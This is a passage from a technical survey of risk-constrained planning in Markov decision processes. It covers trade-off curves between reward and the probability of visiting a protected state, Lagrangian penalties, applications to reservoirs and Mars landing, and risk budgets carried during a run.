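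A required safety level of 0.85 corresponds to λ = 0.15, which lies on the linear piece between 0.043 and 0.188. The endpoints of this piece correspond to the two policies that the lottery policy switches between at that level. These policies differ only in whether the agent waits in state 3. At λ = 0.15, the lottery policy achieves a value of 0.537, which is 40% higher than the more cautious policy achieves alone.

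### The ship and the anchorage

The same authors computed a curve for a larger problem, in which a ship has to reach a port on a river. The ship always moves at speed 1 and chooses its heading. On average, the wind pushes it backwards at 0.5 and towards one bank at 0.75, with random gusts. A ship that steers to cancel the average sideways push advances at only about 0.16. A round island lies between the start and the port. Hitting the island or leaving the navigable part of the river counts as visiting a protected state and ends the run. The ship can also drop anchor in a patch of shallow water near the island and stay safe forever.

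To get a finite MDP, the researchers divided the river into a grid and estimated each transition probability from 100 simulated gusts. They solved the linear program at 12 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35 and evaluated the resulting policies separately. The table gives the outcomes of the lottery policy at three levels of allowed risk.

| Threshold | Reaches the port | Anchors permanently | Hits the island or leaves the river |
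|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0829 | 0.8671 | 0.0500 |
| 0.15 | 0.4013 | 0.4487 | 0.1500 |
| 0.35 | 0.6691 | 0 | 0.3309 |

The policy that reaches the port most often has a visit probability of 0.3309, so a threshold of 0.35 does not restrict it, and the obtainable reward stays constant for all thresholds from 0.3309 up. At a threshold of 0.05, the ship meets the bound mainly by not finishing the journey. It anchors in almost seven out of eight runs.

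The objective here is itself a probability, so the slope of the curve is the number of extra arrivals per extra accident. Every run ends at the port, at anchor or in an accident, so the three probabilities add up to 1. When the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the probability of anchoring falls by 0.418, while the probability of arrival rises by 0.318 and that of an accident by 0.1. About three in four of the extra voyages therefore reach the port. From 0.15 to 0.3309, about three in five do. The slope falls from about 4.3 near λ = 0.05 to about 1.1 just before the curve becomes flat.

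That last figure is still above 1, so a designer who thinks an accident is worse than a failed delivery may want to choose a threshold well before the point where the curve flattens. The curve alone can't determine that choice, because it shows how often arrivals and accidents happen but not how much each one matters.

When the objective is a cost or a payment, the slope gives the change in that amount per unit of probability. *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (2013) varied the allowed collision probability for a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The average cost fell from −19.42 at a threshold of 0.01 to −125.20 at a threshold of 1, where lower is better. In 5,000 simulated runs, the collision frequency stayed close to the chosen threshold.

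Omidi and colleagues also compared the lottery policy with a stationary one they built from the same solution by a standard rule. The two performed equally well at three of the 12 thresholds. At the other nine, the lottery policy was more likely to reach the port, by a relative margin of 0.27% to 15.96%. The largest gain was at λ = 0.0678, where the lottery policy reached the port with probability 0.1600 and the stationary policy with probability 0.1380. The stationary policy's visit probability there was 0.0625, below the permitted 0.0678.

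The stationary policy's probability of arriving changes in jumps as λ varies. At λ = 0.35, the stationary and lottery policies both arrive with probability 0.6691. At λ = 0.3308, just below the point where the bound starts to matter, the stationary policy's probability drops to 0.6204, while the lottery policy's drops by only 0.0001. However, a stationary policy other than the one compared here might do better.

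### Computing the whole curve

The obvious way to draw the curve of reward against threshold is to solve the linear program at many thresholds and join the results with straight lines. Because the curve is concave, the joined line never overstates the reward, but it can miss a corner between two chosen thresholds. An exact method would have to find every corner, and there may be far too many to list.

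Etessami and colleagues prove this with a family of MDPs that have n states and two target states, red and blue. The curve shows the trade-off between the probabilities of reaching the two targets. Its number of corners grows at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of log n, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Their construction starts from a known result about road networks in which every road has two costs, such as time and money. In certain layered networks, the number of routes that are best for some weighting of the two costs grows this fast.

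Such a network can be turned into an MDP by letting the agent choose a road at each junction. The agent moves on with probability 1/2 and has small chances of ending in the red or the blue state. These chances are set so that the total probability of ending in red falls in exact proportion to the route's first cost, and the total probability of ending in blue falls in exact proportion to its second cost. Every corner for the network then becomes a corner for the MDP. No algorithm can list all the MDP's corners in polynomial time, because writing them down would take longer than that.

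Approximating the trade-off takes much less computation than finding it exactly. Etessami and colleagues call a set of achievable points ε-approximate if, for every achievable combination of probabilities, the set contains a point that falls short by at most a factor of 1 + ε in each. Finding such a set takes time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. The factor applies to the probability of staying safe, not to the visit probability, so the error can be large relative to a small allowed risk. With ε = 0.01, the set may represent a policy that is safe with probability 0.99 by one that is safe with probability about 0.98, which roughly doubles the visit probability. Thresholds near 0.01 therefore require an ε well below 0.01.

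The number of objectives affects running time more than the size of the model does. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives an approximation algorithm for long-run averages that takes time exponential in the number of objectives. One reward and one protected set make two objectives, but a designer who wants to see the trade-offs among the reward and ten separate protected rooms has eleven.

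### Closing in from both sides

Forejt and colleagues bound the curve by solving ordinary planning problems with different weightings of the objectives. The best policy for each weighting gives a point that the agent can achieve, which bounds the curve from below. The value of that policy also gives a straight line that no policy can lie above, which bounds the curve from above.

The following steps for the courier leave out the "back" action because the method does not accept its negative reward and no good policy uses the action.

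1. Maximise reward alone. The answer is the point (0.1, 9), and no policy earns more than 9.
2. Minimise visits alone. The answer is (0, 0), from always stopping.
3. The line between these points has slope 90, so maximise the reward minus 90 times the visit probability. Always going long is best, with a value of 5.04. This adds the point (0.01, 5.94) and the upper bound 5.04 + 90λ.
4. The new point has a neighbour on each side, and the lines to them have slopes 594 and 34. Solve the weighted problem for both. Neither produces a policy above its line, so both pieces are exact.

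Solving five planning problems gives the complete curve. After the third, the designer knows that V(0.05) lies between 7.30 and 9. In a larger model, the computer can stop once the gap between these bounds is small enough. A designer who needs the reward at only one threshold can direct the search to that part of the curve.

In the worst case the number of steps is exponential, but in the experiments it was small. Curves for two objectives took between 2 and 11 steps. On a 61,017-state model of a consensus protocol, in which three processes have to agree on a value, linear programming took 144 seconds to answer a question about a single threshold, while the new method produced the entire curve in 1.06 seconds. On a team-formation model with 907,993 states, the linear program ran out of memory, while the new method computed the curve in 12.7 seconds. The largest model, a task scheduler with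 about 2.5 million states, took an hour and a half. Adding a third objective raised the number of steps in the team-formation models from 6 or 7 to around 60.

### Later methods

Forejt and colleagues solve each weighted problem by value iteration, which stops after finitely many rounds and leaves a numerical error. If the computed value is slightly too low, the upper line drawn from it could cut off part of the true curve. Quatmann and Katoen avoid this by drawing the line from a guaranteed upper bound on the weighted value and taking the point from a policy whose value is close to that bound. Numerical error then widens the gap between the bounds, but the curve stays between them. *Sound value iteration*, a variant that maintains error bounds as it runs, can supply the guaranteed upper bound. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes an implementation in the model checker Storm that also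 handles several objectives. Over 130 test problems, its fastest version was competitive even with ordinary value iteration, which offers no guarantee.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, propose an algorithm that traces the exact curve from corner to corner. They prove that the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in a single state, as they do throughout the six-state table above. The algorithm finds a first corner by solving one planning problem. It then evaluates every policy that differs from the current one in one state, identifies the neighbouring corners, and repeats the search from each of them. In a model with 1,000 states and five actions in each, it evaluates 4,000 policies per corner, out of 5¹⁰⁰⁰ policies in total.

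The walk takes one round per corner, so it is still slow on the networks of Etessami and colleagues. The proof also assumes that the designer discounts every objective and that a run can start in any state. A discounted count of visits differs from the probability of a visit, so the theorem does not directly cover the bounded problem, although the six-state example follows the same pattern.

For models too large to analyse whole, *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) gives a method for bounding the curve of each part from below and above, then combining these bounds into bounds for the whole. The parts could be the floors of a building with many similar floors. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) extends the range of questions that can be answered by adding convex optimisation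 of total rewards under constraints.

D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)*, sample policies and simulate runs of each instead of calculating the curve exhaustively. Their program draws a confidence band around the curve, and with enough sampling the band converges to a statistically sound one. Until then, the program may not have sampled some good policies, so the estimated reward at a given risk may be too low.

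## Penalties for visits, and how to choose a threshold

Instead of bounding the visit probability, a designer can subtract a fixed penalty u from the reward whenever a run enters a protected state. Write R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π and q(π) for its visit probability. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest value of

R(π) − u q(π).

As at the corners of the trade-off curve, some stationary deterministic policy solves this problem when every run ends. For the courier with the long and short routes, one of three policies is always best:

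| Policy | Score with penalty u | Best when u is |
|---|---|---|
| Always short, then push on | 9 − 0.1u | below 34 |
| Always long | 5.94 − 0.01u | between 34 and 594 |
| Always stop | 0 | above 594 |

Most changes to the penalty don't affect the robot's behavior. It takes the short route, with a visit probability of 0.1, at any penalty from 1 to 33, and the long route, with a visit probability of 0.01, at any penalty from 35 to 590. No penalty makes a deterministic planner choose a visit probability of 0.05. At exactly 34, both routes score 5.6, and so does any random choice between them, so the score doesn't favor any visit probability between 0.01 and 0.1 over another.

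A penalty can also miss the best deterministic policy for a given threshold. The third route from the previous section has a visit probability of 0.05 and a reward of 7. It is the best choice without lotteries at λ = 0.05, but no penalty makes it optimal. Even at a penalty of 34, which favours it most, it scores 5.3, while the other two routes each score 5.6.

Designers often just choose a very large penalty, but with a penalty of 1,000, the courier never leaves the start. Taleghan and Dietterich (2018), in *Efficient Exploration for Constrained MDPs*, describe using a large penalty as a standard approach and object that it doesn't measure the remaining risk or show whether any policy can control it.

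### The multiplier is a price

The Lagrangian connects the penalty to the bound. It adds to the reward a credit of u for each unit of allowed visit probability that the policy leaves unused:

L(π, u) = R(π) + u ( λ − q(π) ), with u ≥ 0.

Let g(u) be the highest value of L over all policies. If a policy meets the bound, the bracket is not negative, so R(π) ≤ L(π, u) ≤ g(u). Each u therefore gives an upper limit on the obtainable reward V(λ). For the courier with λ = 0.05,

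g(u) = max{ 9 − 0.05u, 5.94 + 0.04u, 0.05u }.

This falls until u = 34 and rises afterwards. Its lowest value is 7.30, exactly the reward that the linear program found.

The lowest upper limit always equals V(λ) in a finite model where some policy meets the bound and the obtainable reward is finite, because lotteries make the trade-off curve concave. Ávila and Junca prove this for the case where the objective is the probability of reaching a goal. In their flagged model, the agent receives 1 for each step at the goal and pays u for each step with the flag at 1, so the Lagrangian becomes a single long-run average plus the constant uλ. Duality for linear programs then lets them exchange the maximum over policies with the minimum over u. They also obtain the condition

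u ( λ − q(π) ) = 0

at the optimum. Either the policy uses all of the allowed risk, or the price of risk is 0.

If no policy meets the threshold, g has no lowest value. For example, at the junction with the detour and the shortcut, the minimum visit probability is 0.25. With λ = 0.2, the bracket is at most −0.05 for every policy, so g(u) falls without limit as u grows.

The best u is also the slope of the trade-off curve. Suppose u* gives the lowest value of g at the threshold λ. Replacing λ with another threshold λ′ changes L by u*(λ′ − λ) for every policy, so

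V(λ′) ≤ V(λ) + u*(λ′ − λ).

The line with slope u* through the point at λ therefore never passes below the curve. Only one slope has this property where the curve is straight, but a range of slopes has it at a corner. For the courier at λ = 0.01, any slope u between 34 and 594 has it.

Every binding threshold therefore implies a penalty for a visit. The policy for λ = 0.05 is also optimal when a visit has value −34, although at that value either route is equally good. Since a delivery by the long route is worth 6, the implied penalty is equivalent to a little under six deliveries. For a threshold between 0 and 0.01, the penalty is 594, or 99 deliveries.

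### Finding the multiplier and mixing two policies

To solve the bounded problem with an ordinary planner, one can search for the right penalty. The search relies on the fact that a higher penalty never leads to a higher visit probability. To see this, let π₁ be best at u₁ and π₂ best at a higher penalty u₂. Then

R(π₁) − u₁ q(π₁) ≥ R(π₂) − u₁ q(π₂),

R(π₂) − u₂ q(π₂) ≥ R(π₁) − u₂ q(π₁).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the rewards gives (u₂ − u₁)( q(π₁) − q(π₂) ) ≥ 0, so π₁ visits at least as often as π₂.

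For the courier with λ = 0.05, the planner starts with penalties of 0 and 1,000. At 0 the robot takes the short route, which breaks the bound, and at 1,000 it stops. The planner then tries 500, halfway between, and gets the long route, which meets the bound, so the smallest penalty that works is between 0 and 500. After ten halvings the interval is less than 1 wide, and the robot takes the short route at penalties just below 34 and the long route just above.

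If the planner simply returned the long route, the robot would earn 5.94 and leave 0.04 of its allowed risk unused. It can instead take the short route with a probability w chosen so that

0.1w + 0.01(1 − w) = 0.05.

This gives w = 4/9, the same policy as before, with a reward of 7.30. The two routes tie for best at a penalty of 34, and the lottery uses all of the allowed risk, so its reward equals the upper limit g(34).

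The search is harder when the designer discounts reward but not visits. In the earlier example, the agent can wait or do a job at each step, and a job earns 1 and then ends the run in a protected state with probability 0.1. With γ = 1/2 and a penalty of 2, the agent should work for three steps and then wait forever, because a fourth job would earn only 0.125 in discounted reward and add an expected penalty of 0.2. No stationary policy can make this switch. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that their learning algorithm, which looks for stationary deterministic policies, may oscillate in such cases.

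### From reservoirs to Mars

Water engineers were using this method in the 1970s. *Optimum Reservoir Operating Policies and the Imposition of a Reliability Constraint* (Askew, 1974) showed that the policies with the highest expected dollar benefits could have a significant probability of failure. Askew proposed charging a fixed penalty for each failure and using simulation to check that the resulting policy met the limit on that probability. Later that year, in *Chance‐constrained dynamic programing and the optimization of water resource systems*, Askew built the search for the penalty into the dynamic program and applied it to four systems. The penalty was chosen to meet the limit, so it did not have to equal the real cost of a failure.

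Rossman's 1977 work on reservoir management used a Lagrangian to limit the expected number of failures. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, cite it as an early source for MDPs with a bound on the probability of failure.

Geibel and Wysotzki weight the reward instead. Their algorithm maximises ξR(π) − q(π), which is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ per visit. It starts at ξ = 0, where only risk matters, and raises ξ until the visit probability from some starting state exceeds the threshold. They tested it on a six-by-six grid where each move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.21, reaching a goal is worth 1, and the threshold is 0.13. The policy that ignored risk exceeded the threshold from two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, which makes the penalty for a visit about 1.56 times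 the reward for a goal, and found a policy that met the threshold from every square outside the protected set.

*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) applies the method to choosing a landing spot on real Martian terrain, using a map with four million possible positions. After landing, a rover has to drive to several scientific targets. The planner minimises the expected driving distance while limiting the probability of landing on rocks or a steep slope, so the multiplier is measured in metres of driving.

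| Allowed failure probability | Multiplier (m) | Failure probability of the policy | Expected drive (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.016% | 644.82 |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 |

In the middle row, the policy uses less than a sixth of the allowed risk. The best aiming point jumps from one target to another at a multiplier of about 800, so no multiplier gives a failure probability of 0.1%. The planner uses the policy on the safe side of the jump instead of mixing the policies on either side. Ono and colleagues' error bound implies that no permitted policy could shorten the expected drive by more than 0.67 metres.

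The planner limits the expected number of steps in forbidden states, which is never below the visit probability. In a separate path-planning test with a limit of 10%, the expected number was 0.087 and the vehicle failed in 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs. The expected number was below the limit because it jumps from one policy to the next and because the search has a tolerance. The failure rate was lower still because the planner counts steps instead of visits. On the Mars map with a limit of 0.1%, the search needed 16 rounds of planning on average and took about three minutes.

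### Price or limit

Expected-utility theory supports putting a penalty on visits. A rational agent assigns a number to every outcome and chooses the option with the highest average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms behaves this way. A visit to the records room is an outcome, so it should have a number too.

A bound violates one of these axioms, independence. Suppose the designer must use either the long or the short route for every delivery, with a threshold of 0.05. The threshold rules out the short route, so the designer chooses the long one. Then suppose that 60% of deliveries are cancelled at random before the robot sets off. The short route's overall visit probability falls to 0.04 and its reward to 3.6, compared with 2.4 for the long route, so the designer switches to the short one. The cancellations reverse the choice of route even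 though they don't affect the deliveries that go ahead.

Separate bounds can also waste reward. If two copies of the courier's building have thresholds of 0.05 and 0.005, the total reward is 7.30 + 2.97 = 10.27. Moving 0.005 of the allowed risk from the first building to the second raises the total to 13.07 without changing the total expected number of visits, because reward changes by 34 per unit of risk in the first building and 594 in the second. Using the same penalty per visit in both buildings would prevent this waste.

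A designer may still not have a number to give. In *A Min-Max Approach to Reservoir Management*, Orlovsky, Rinaldi and Soncini-Sessa aim to supply water downstream and limit peaks in storage, two goals they call "conflicting and incommensurable". They look for a set of efficient operating rules instead of a single optimum. Someone must still choose a rule from that set, and setting a threshold is one way to do so. Ono and colleagues report that the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit on failure, and Taleghan and Dietterich find constraints easier to explain to stakeholders than other measures of risk.

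A threshold implies a penalty for visits, given by the multiplier. This penalty measures how much the robot would gain from extra risk, not how much harm a visit does to anyone else. The same threshold of 0.05 implies a penalty of 34 when the courier begins at the start and 45 when it begins in the corridor, although the files are equally sensitive in both cases. Likewise, the Mars results do not show that losing a rover is no worse than 725 metres of driving.

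The best argument for a bound is that the risk may fall on someone who gets none of the reward. With a penalty of 100, the courier robot takes the long route. If the payment for a delivery by the short route rises from 10 to 30, the robot switches to that route, and the visit probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The people whose files are in the records room then face ten times the risk because someone else's delivery pays more. A bound of 0.05 would have kept the visit probability at or below 0.05, whatever the payment.

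This also answers the objection about cancelled deliveries. The owners of the files were promised a limit on the chance that the robot enters the room. Cancellations lower that chance, so the robot can take more risk on the remaining deliveries without breaking the promise. The case of the two buildings also looks different if they have different owners, because the extra reward comes from doubling the second owner's risk.

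The real weakness of a bound is that it treats risk below the limit as free. If a delivery by the short route were worth 6.7 instead of 10, the bounded planner would still raise the visit probability from 0.01 to 0.05, in exchange for 0.04 of extra reward. The designer can prevent this by using a price and a bound together:

maximise R(π) − c q(π) subject to q(π) ≤ λ.

With a penalty of c = 20 and a bound of λ = 0.05, the courier keeps its visit probability at 0.01 when each unit of extra risk earns a reward of only 1, and raises it to 0.05 when each unit earns 34. The penalty makes the problem no harder to solve because it only changes the rewards in the linear program. The penalty alone is enough if a visit harms only the designer, but the bound should stay if it harms others. Even a rough penalty then keeps the courier from taking all the risk they tolerate for almost no reward.

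### Choosing the number

The designer should first compute the minimum visit probability m(s₀). Ono and colleagues' algorithm includes this check, and Geibel and Wysotzki's performs it by starting with no weight on reward. If m(s₀) is above the threshold, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues look for a policy with the highest reward among those with the lowest possible risk. That is a reasonable fallback for an agent that must act, but a designer who can still cancel the mission may prefer to do so.

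A threshold just above the minimum may be achievable only by policies that earn little reward. The courier, for example, can meet a threshold of 0 by never setting off. Taleghan and Dietterich found a similar loss of reward on a small grid with two catastrophic states. Cutting the risk from 0.185 to 0.1 had little effect on reward, but moving the last of the weight from reward to risk greatly reduced reward while lowering risk very little.

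Even a designer who rejects penalties as a basis for the decision can use the implied penalty to check a proposed threshold. At λ = 0.05, the courier's designer can ask whether 34 units of reward justify one visit to the records room. If they clearly don't, the threshold is too high. In the Mars example, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% adds seven metres to the expected drive and cuts the failure probability by a factor of about 60, which seems worthwhile for any mission.

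Corners are natural choices for the threshold because they need no randomization and require less precise judgement about harm. A designer who can only say that the penalty for a visit should be between 50 and 500 can still choose a threshold of 0.01, because every penalty in that range selects the long route, which has that visit probability. A threshold of 0.05, by contrast, matches only one penalty, 34.

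The designer may also be able to change parts of the system other than the threshold. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, minimised the driving distance of a proposed Mars rover under a fixed limit on the risk of mission failure, and solved the problem again for different design parameters. A better sensor or a locked door may lower the minimum visit probability enough for the robot to be useful under a low threshold.

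### Repeated missions

A threshold that sounds strict for one mission can be loose for a whole programme. If each of n independent missions has visit probability λ, the probability of at least one visit is

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

| Missions | Probability of at least one visit at 0.01 each | Threshold per mission for a total of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.00051 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.000051 |

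Missions are often not independent, because they share a map or a sensor. If each of 100 missions has a 0.01 probability of a visit, the probability of at least one visit could be as low as 0.01, if either all the missions make a visit or none do, or as high as 1. By Boole's inequality, dividing the total probability allowed by the number of missions gives a safe threshold for each mission, however they depend on each other. For 100 missions and a total of 5%, the threshold is 0.0005, only slightly stricter than the one for independent missions.

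Lowering the threshold λ from 0.01 to 0.0005 cuts the courier's reward per mission from 5.94 to about 0.30, because the courier then sets off only one time in twenty. If the designer finds both figures unacceptable, no threshold will help, and the building or the robot has to change.

The total that matters depends on who bears the risk. If every mission passes the same records room, its owner faces the risk of the whole series, but if each passes a different customer's room, customers may care about a limit per mission. Ono and colleagues mention that ground controllers for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity used thresholds of 91% and 96% for the probability of a safe landing when deciding whether to correct the spacecraft's course. If the landings had been independent and exactly at these limits, the chance of losing at least one rover would have been 12.6%, and the chance of losing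 both 0.36%. The first figure matters more to a team whose instruments are on one rover, and the second to an agency that needs at least one to survive.

The designer could instead place a single bound of 0.05 on the whole series of 100 missions and let the planner divide the risk. This would allow a strange policy in which the robot chooses at random once, before the series begins, either to work every mission by the long route, with probability 0.079, or to stay at the start throughout. The probability of at least one visit is then 0.079 × 0.634 = 0.05, and the policy earns about 47 in total, compared with 30 under a limit of 0.0005 per mission. It earns more because visits after the first do not count toward the bound. Limiting the expected number of visits to 0.05 removes this advantage.

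A penalty per visit doesn't need to be adjusted for the number of missions. With a penalty of 50, the courier takes the long route every time, whether it has one delivery to make or a thousand. This is the right behaviour if each visit adds the same amount of harm. But if the first visit does most of the harm, for example because a single look at the files is enough to leak them, the same penalty makes the courier too cautious after that visit.

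## Spending the allowed risk while the agent acts

The threshold λ limits the visit probability as calculated before the run begins. During the run, random transitions take the agent to states from which a visit is more or less likely. The visit probability from the current point can therefore rise well above λ without violating the bound.

Suppose the environment moves a courier robot left or right at a fork, with probability 1/2 each. On either side, the robot can end the run safely for no reward or take a risky action that enters a protected state with probability 0.1. The risky action has an expected reward of 10 on the left and 5 on the right. If the probability of visiting a protected state must be at most λ = 0.05, the best policy always takes the risky action on the left and never on the right. Its visit probability is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Under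 this policy, the visit probability rises to 0.1, twice the threshold, once the robot has gone left, and falls to 0 once it has gone right.

The designer may want the limit of 0.05 to hold on each side as well. The robot can then take the risky action at most half the time on either side, so it earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. The stricter requirement lowers the reward by 1.25 and moves some visits from the left to the right, but the overall visit probability is still 0.05.

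Operations researchers long ago distinguished total probability constraints, which average over everything that might happen, from conditional ones, which must hold given what the planner has already observed. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, trace the field to a model for scheduling heating oil at Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather made that impossible, so the model required the policy to hold only with high probability. If that were a total constraint, the company could run short more often after a cold autumn as long as it ran short less often after a mild one.

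### Planning again partway through

In ordinary planning, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it is why dynamic programming works. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a constraint on average behaviour can make the only optimal policy violate this principle. The same thing happens at the fork. If the robot plans again there with a threshold of 0.05, its original plan breaks the limit on the left and earns less reward than it could on the right.

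Planning again with the same threshold can also break the original bound. Suppose a robot can do any number of jobs, each with a 0.02 chance of entering a protected state. With λ = 0.05, it plans to do two jobs and stop, for a visit probability of 0.0396. After finishing the first job safely, it plans again and finds that two more jobs fit within 0.05. If it replans this way after every safe job, it never reaches a planned stop. Each plan meets the limit, but the probability of a visit within fifty jobs, measured from the start, is 0.64.

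Haviv points out that constraining each run, instead of the average over runs, avoids the conflict with Bellman's principle. This doesn't work for limiting the probability of a visit, because each run either enters a protected state or doesn't. Any limit below 1 on each run would therefore forbid visits altogether.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2012) resolves Haviv's example by letting the constraint change at later states. At the fork, the threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.1 on the left and 0 on the right. With these thresholds, the rest of the original plan is optimal on both sides.

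### The case for a limit in every state

Some designers would not accept a threshold that doubles partway through a run. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) want to bound the probability of a hazard in every state, with autonomous driving in mind. In each state the agent should choose the best-performing action that meets the limit, or the least unsafe action if none does. They also want the policy to be deterministic so that it is easier to explain. Together, these requirements rule out the risky action on both sides of the fork, and the reward falls to 0.

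Their requirement is attractive because a passenger on an icy road gets no comfort from hearing that the car would have driven very carefully on a dry one. Customers who bear unequal risks under a lottery policy have the same complaint.

But if the same person bears the risk on both sides, the case for the stricter limit is weak. That person faces a probability of 0.05 under either policy, so the stricter limit gives up a quarter of the reward without reducing that person's risk.

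A limit that applies in every state can also be impossible to meet, because the agent may by chance reach a state whose minimum visit probability is already above λ. This is why Lee and colleagues need the clause about the least unsafe action. A bound set only at the start of the run avoids this problem because it averages over all runs, including the unlucky ones.

Their requirement causes a further problem for learning algorithms. In their example, an agent moves along a row of two states with a failure state at the left end and a goal at the right end. Every step costs 1, so short runs score better, even those that end in failure. In the left-hand state the agent can aim left or right, and it moves the way it aims with probability 0.7. In the right-hand state it has no choice: it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise goes back. The failure probability from the left-hand state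 depends on what the agent does now and on what it does whenever it returns:

| Action now | Aims right on every return | Aims left on every return |
|---|---|---|
| Aim left | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Aim right | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The limit on the failure probability is 0.85. A simple learner that currently aims right calculates that aiming left has a failure probability of 0.82, which is within the limit, and switches because aiming left gives shorter runs. Once it aims left every time, the failure probability is 0.89, so it switches back. It then calculates 0.82 for aiming left again and keeps switching forever.

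The problem arises from requiring the same action at every return. An agent with memory could aim left the first time and right each time it returns. Its failure probability would be 0.82 at the start and 0.59 after a return, so it would stay within the limit throughout.

Lee and colleagues keep the single action per state and stop the cycle by never readmitting an action that has failed the test. Their algorithm estimates the probability of failure within one step, then within two steps, and so on up to a horizon N, and rules out an action if any of these estimates exceeds the threshold. The one-step estimate does not depend on later choices, so the later estimates build on a stable one. The set of remaining actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. They tested the method on a grid with a cliff, where half of all moves go in a random direction. Over a wide range of thresholds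 around 0.8, ordinary value iteration classified its current policy as safe when it was not. The new method, with N = 15, showed no such violations. It is somewhat too cautious because its estimates tend to be too high, and it limits only the probability of failure within N steps.

### Whether information can make things worse

The choice between the two readings also affects the value of information. A sensor should never have negative value, because an agent can ignore it. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example of a chance-constrained problem in which information has negative value and perfect information is worse than an imperfect sample.

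The courier example can reproduce this ordering. Suppose the robot has to pass a records room whose door is open with probability 0.05. The robot is certain to roll in if the door is open and cannot enter if it is closed. Setting off earns 10 and staying put earns 0. With λ = 0.05 and no information about the door, the robot is allowed to set off, which earns 10.

A camera that shows the robot the door in advance lowers its expected reward if the limit must hold after the robot has seen the picture. The robot sets off when the door is closed. When the door is open, setting off is certain to cause a visit, so the robot may do so with probability at most 0.05. Its expected reward is 9.5 + 0.025 = 9.525, and the value of the camera is −0.475. A worse camera, which detects an open door only 80% of the time and gives no false alarms, lowers the expected reward less, to 9.62, so its value is −0.38.

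If the visit probability is bounded from the start of the run, neither camera can reduce the obtainable reward, because the robot can still set off every time with a visit probability of 0.05. New information reduces the obtainable reward only when it changes what the constraint requires.

Even then, part of the loss arises because the objective doesn't reward avoiding more visits than the limit requires. The perfect camera cuts the visit probability from 0.05 to 0.0025. The robot gives up 0.475 of reward for 0.0475 fewer visits on average, or 10 per visit avoided. The camera is therefore preferable for anyone who considers a visit worse than losing 10 units of reward.

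Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, objected that Blau had only sketched the wider conclusions about Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics. The dispute ran for over a decade. *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* compared the best values obtainable under different assumptions about what the planner knows. Jagannathan recast the problem with a utility function and found no anomaly. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, answered that the recast problem was not equivalent to the original, so Blau's example stood. Jagannathan, in *Response*, offered a counterexample to LaValle's argument, and *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it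 is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint. LaValle's point seems right, though limited. A utility function may state what the designer wants better, but it doesn't change how a chance constraint behaves.

### Carrying a risk budget

To follow a bound from the start of the run, the agent has to know how much risk it may still take. It can carry this number, its risk budget b, as part of its state. The budget starts at λ. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also chooses a new budget b′(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. Two rules limit the choice:

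Σₐ π(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) b′(s′) ≤ b,

b′(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every s′.

Here π(a) is the probability of action a at this step, and m is the minimum visit probability from a state, achieved by the safest policy. In a protected state, m equals 1. The average of the new budgets must not exceed the agent's current budget, and each state's new budget must be at least its m.

These rules guarantee that, from a state s with budget b, the probability of visiting a protected state within n steps is at most b. For n = 0, this probability is 1 in a protected state, where the budget is at least 1, and 0 elsewhere, so the claim holds. If it holds for n steps, then the probability of a visit within n + 1 steps is an average over next states s′ of probabilities that are each at most b′(s′), and that average is at most b. The claim therefore holds for every n, and the same bound applies to the probability of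 ever making a visit. From the start, that probability is at most λ.

The agent also always has an allowed choice. It can take the safest action and give every next state exactly its minimum, because the average of those minimums is m(s), which never exceeds the budget.

At the fork, a budget of 0.05 can become 0.1 on the left and 0 on the right. The risky action on the left needs 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which equals the robot's budget there. The same bookkeeping can also enforce a limit on each side if the designer requires both new budgets to be at most 0.05.

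The budget also keeps the robot from always planning one more job. After a safe first job, its new budget solves 0.02 + 0.98b′ = 0.05, which gives 0.0306. After a safe second job, the budget is 0.0108. A third job would require a budget of 0.02, so the robot may do it with probability at most 0.54, and after that it has to stop. Each job reduces the budget by slightly less than 0.02 because only the runs that survive the job need any budget afterward.

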